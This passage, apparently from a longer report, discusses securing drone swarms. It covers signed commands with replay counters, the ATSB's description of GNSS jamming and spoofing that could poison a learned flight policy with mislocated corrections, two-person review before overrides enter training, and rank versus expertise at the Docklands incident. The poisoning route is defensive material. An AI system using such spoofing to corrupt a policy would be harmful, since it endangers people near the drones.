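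Encryption and digital signatures are the standard defence. The drone accepts a command only if it carries a valid signature from an authorised controller. Each command also includes a number that increases every time, so an attacker cannot record a genuine "turn left" and resend it later. The drone must be able to check signatures without contacting a distant server, since an override may come when the network is failing. The proposed Part 108 includes cybersecurity requirements.

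A signature shows who sent a command, but not whether the command was sensible or the drone's reported position was correct. The ATSB describes how an attacker can jam satellite navigation signals and then substitute false ones, which makes a drone report the wrong position. A genuine correction would then enter the training data with the wrong location, and the policy could learn to turn left to avoid a crane where there is none. The ATSB ruled out such an attack at Docklands by comparing the positions on the control screen with security camera footage. An engineer can likewise check the reported position against the drone's own video before using a correction for training.

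For these reasons, permission to fly a drone should be separate from permission to train the policy. Any trained operator on duty should be able to override a drone without asking, since there may be only seconds to act. The system should then quarantine the record of the override until a second person decides whether it may be used in training. To corrupt the policy, an attacker would have to deceive the reviewer as well as break into the link. Operators could also make an awkward emergency turn without worrying that 100 drones would copy it.

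Rank is a poor basis for either permission. At Docklands, the copilot was the company's chief remote pilot and so senior to the pilot in command, but had flown only one show in the previous six months and lacked CASA's approval to command a swarm. Before the launch, the pilot in command pointed out that they had measured the wind only at ground level. The copilot thought the conditions were suitable, and they took no measurement higher up. Whoever reviews corrections should know how the drones behave in the air and be free to reject a correction from a more senior colleague.
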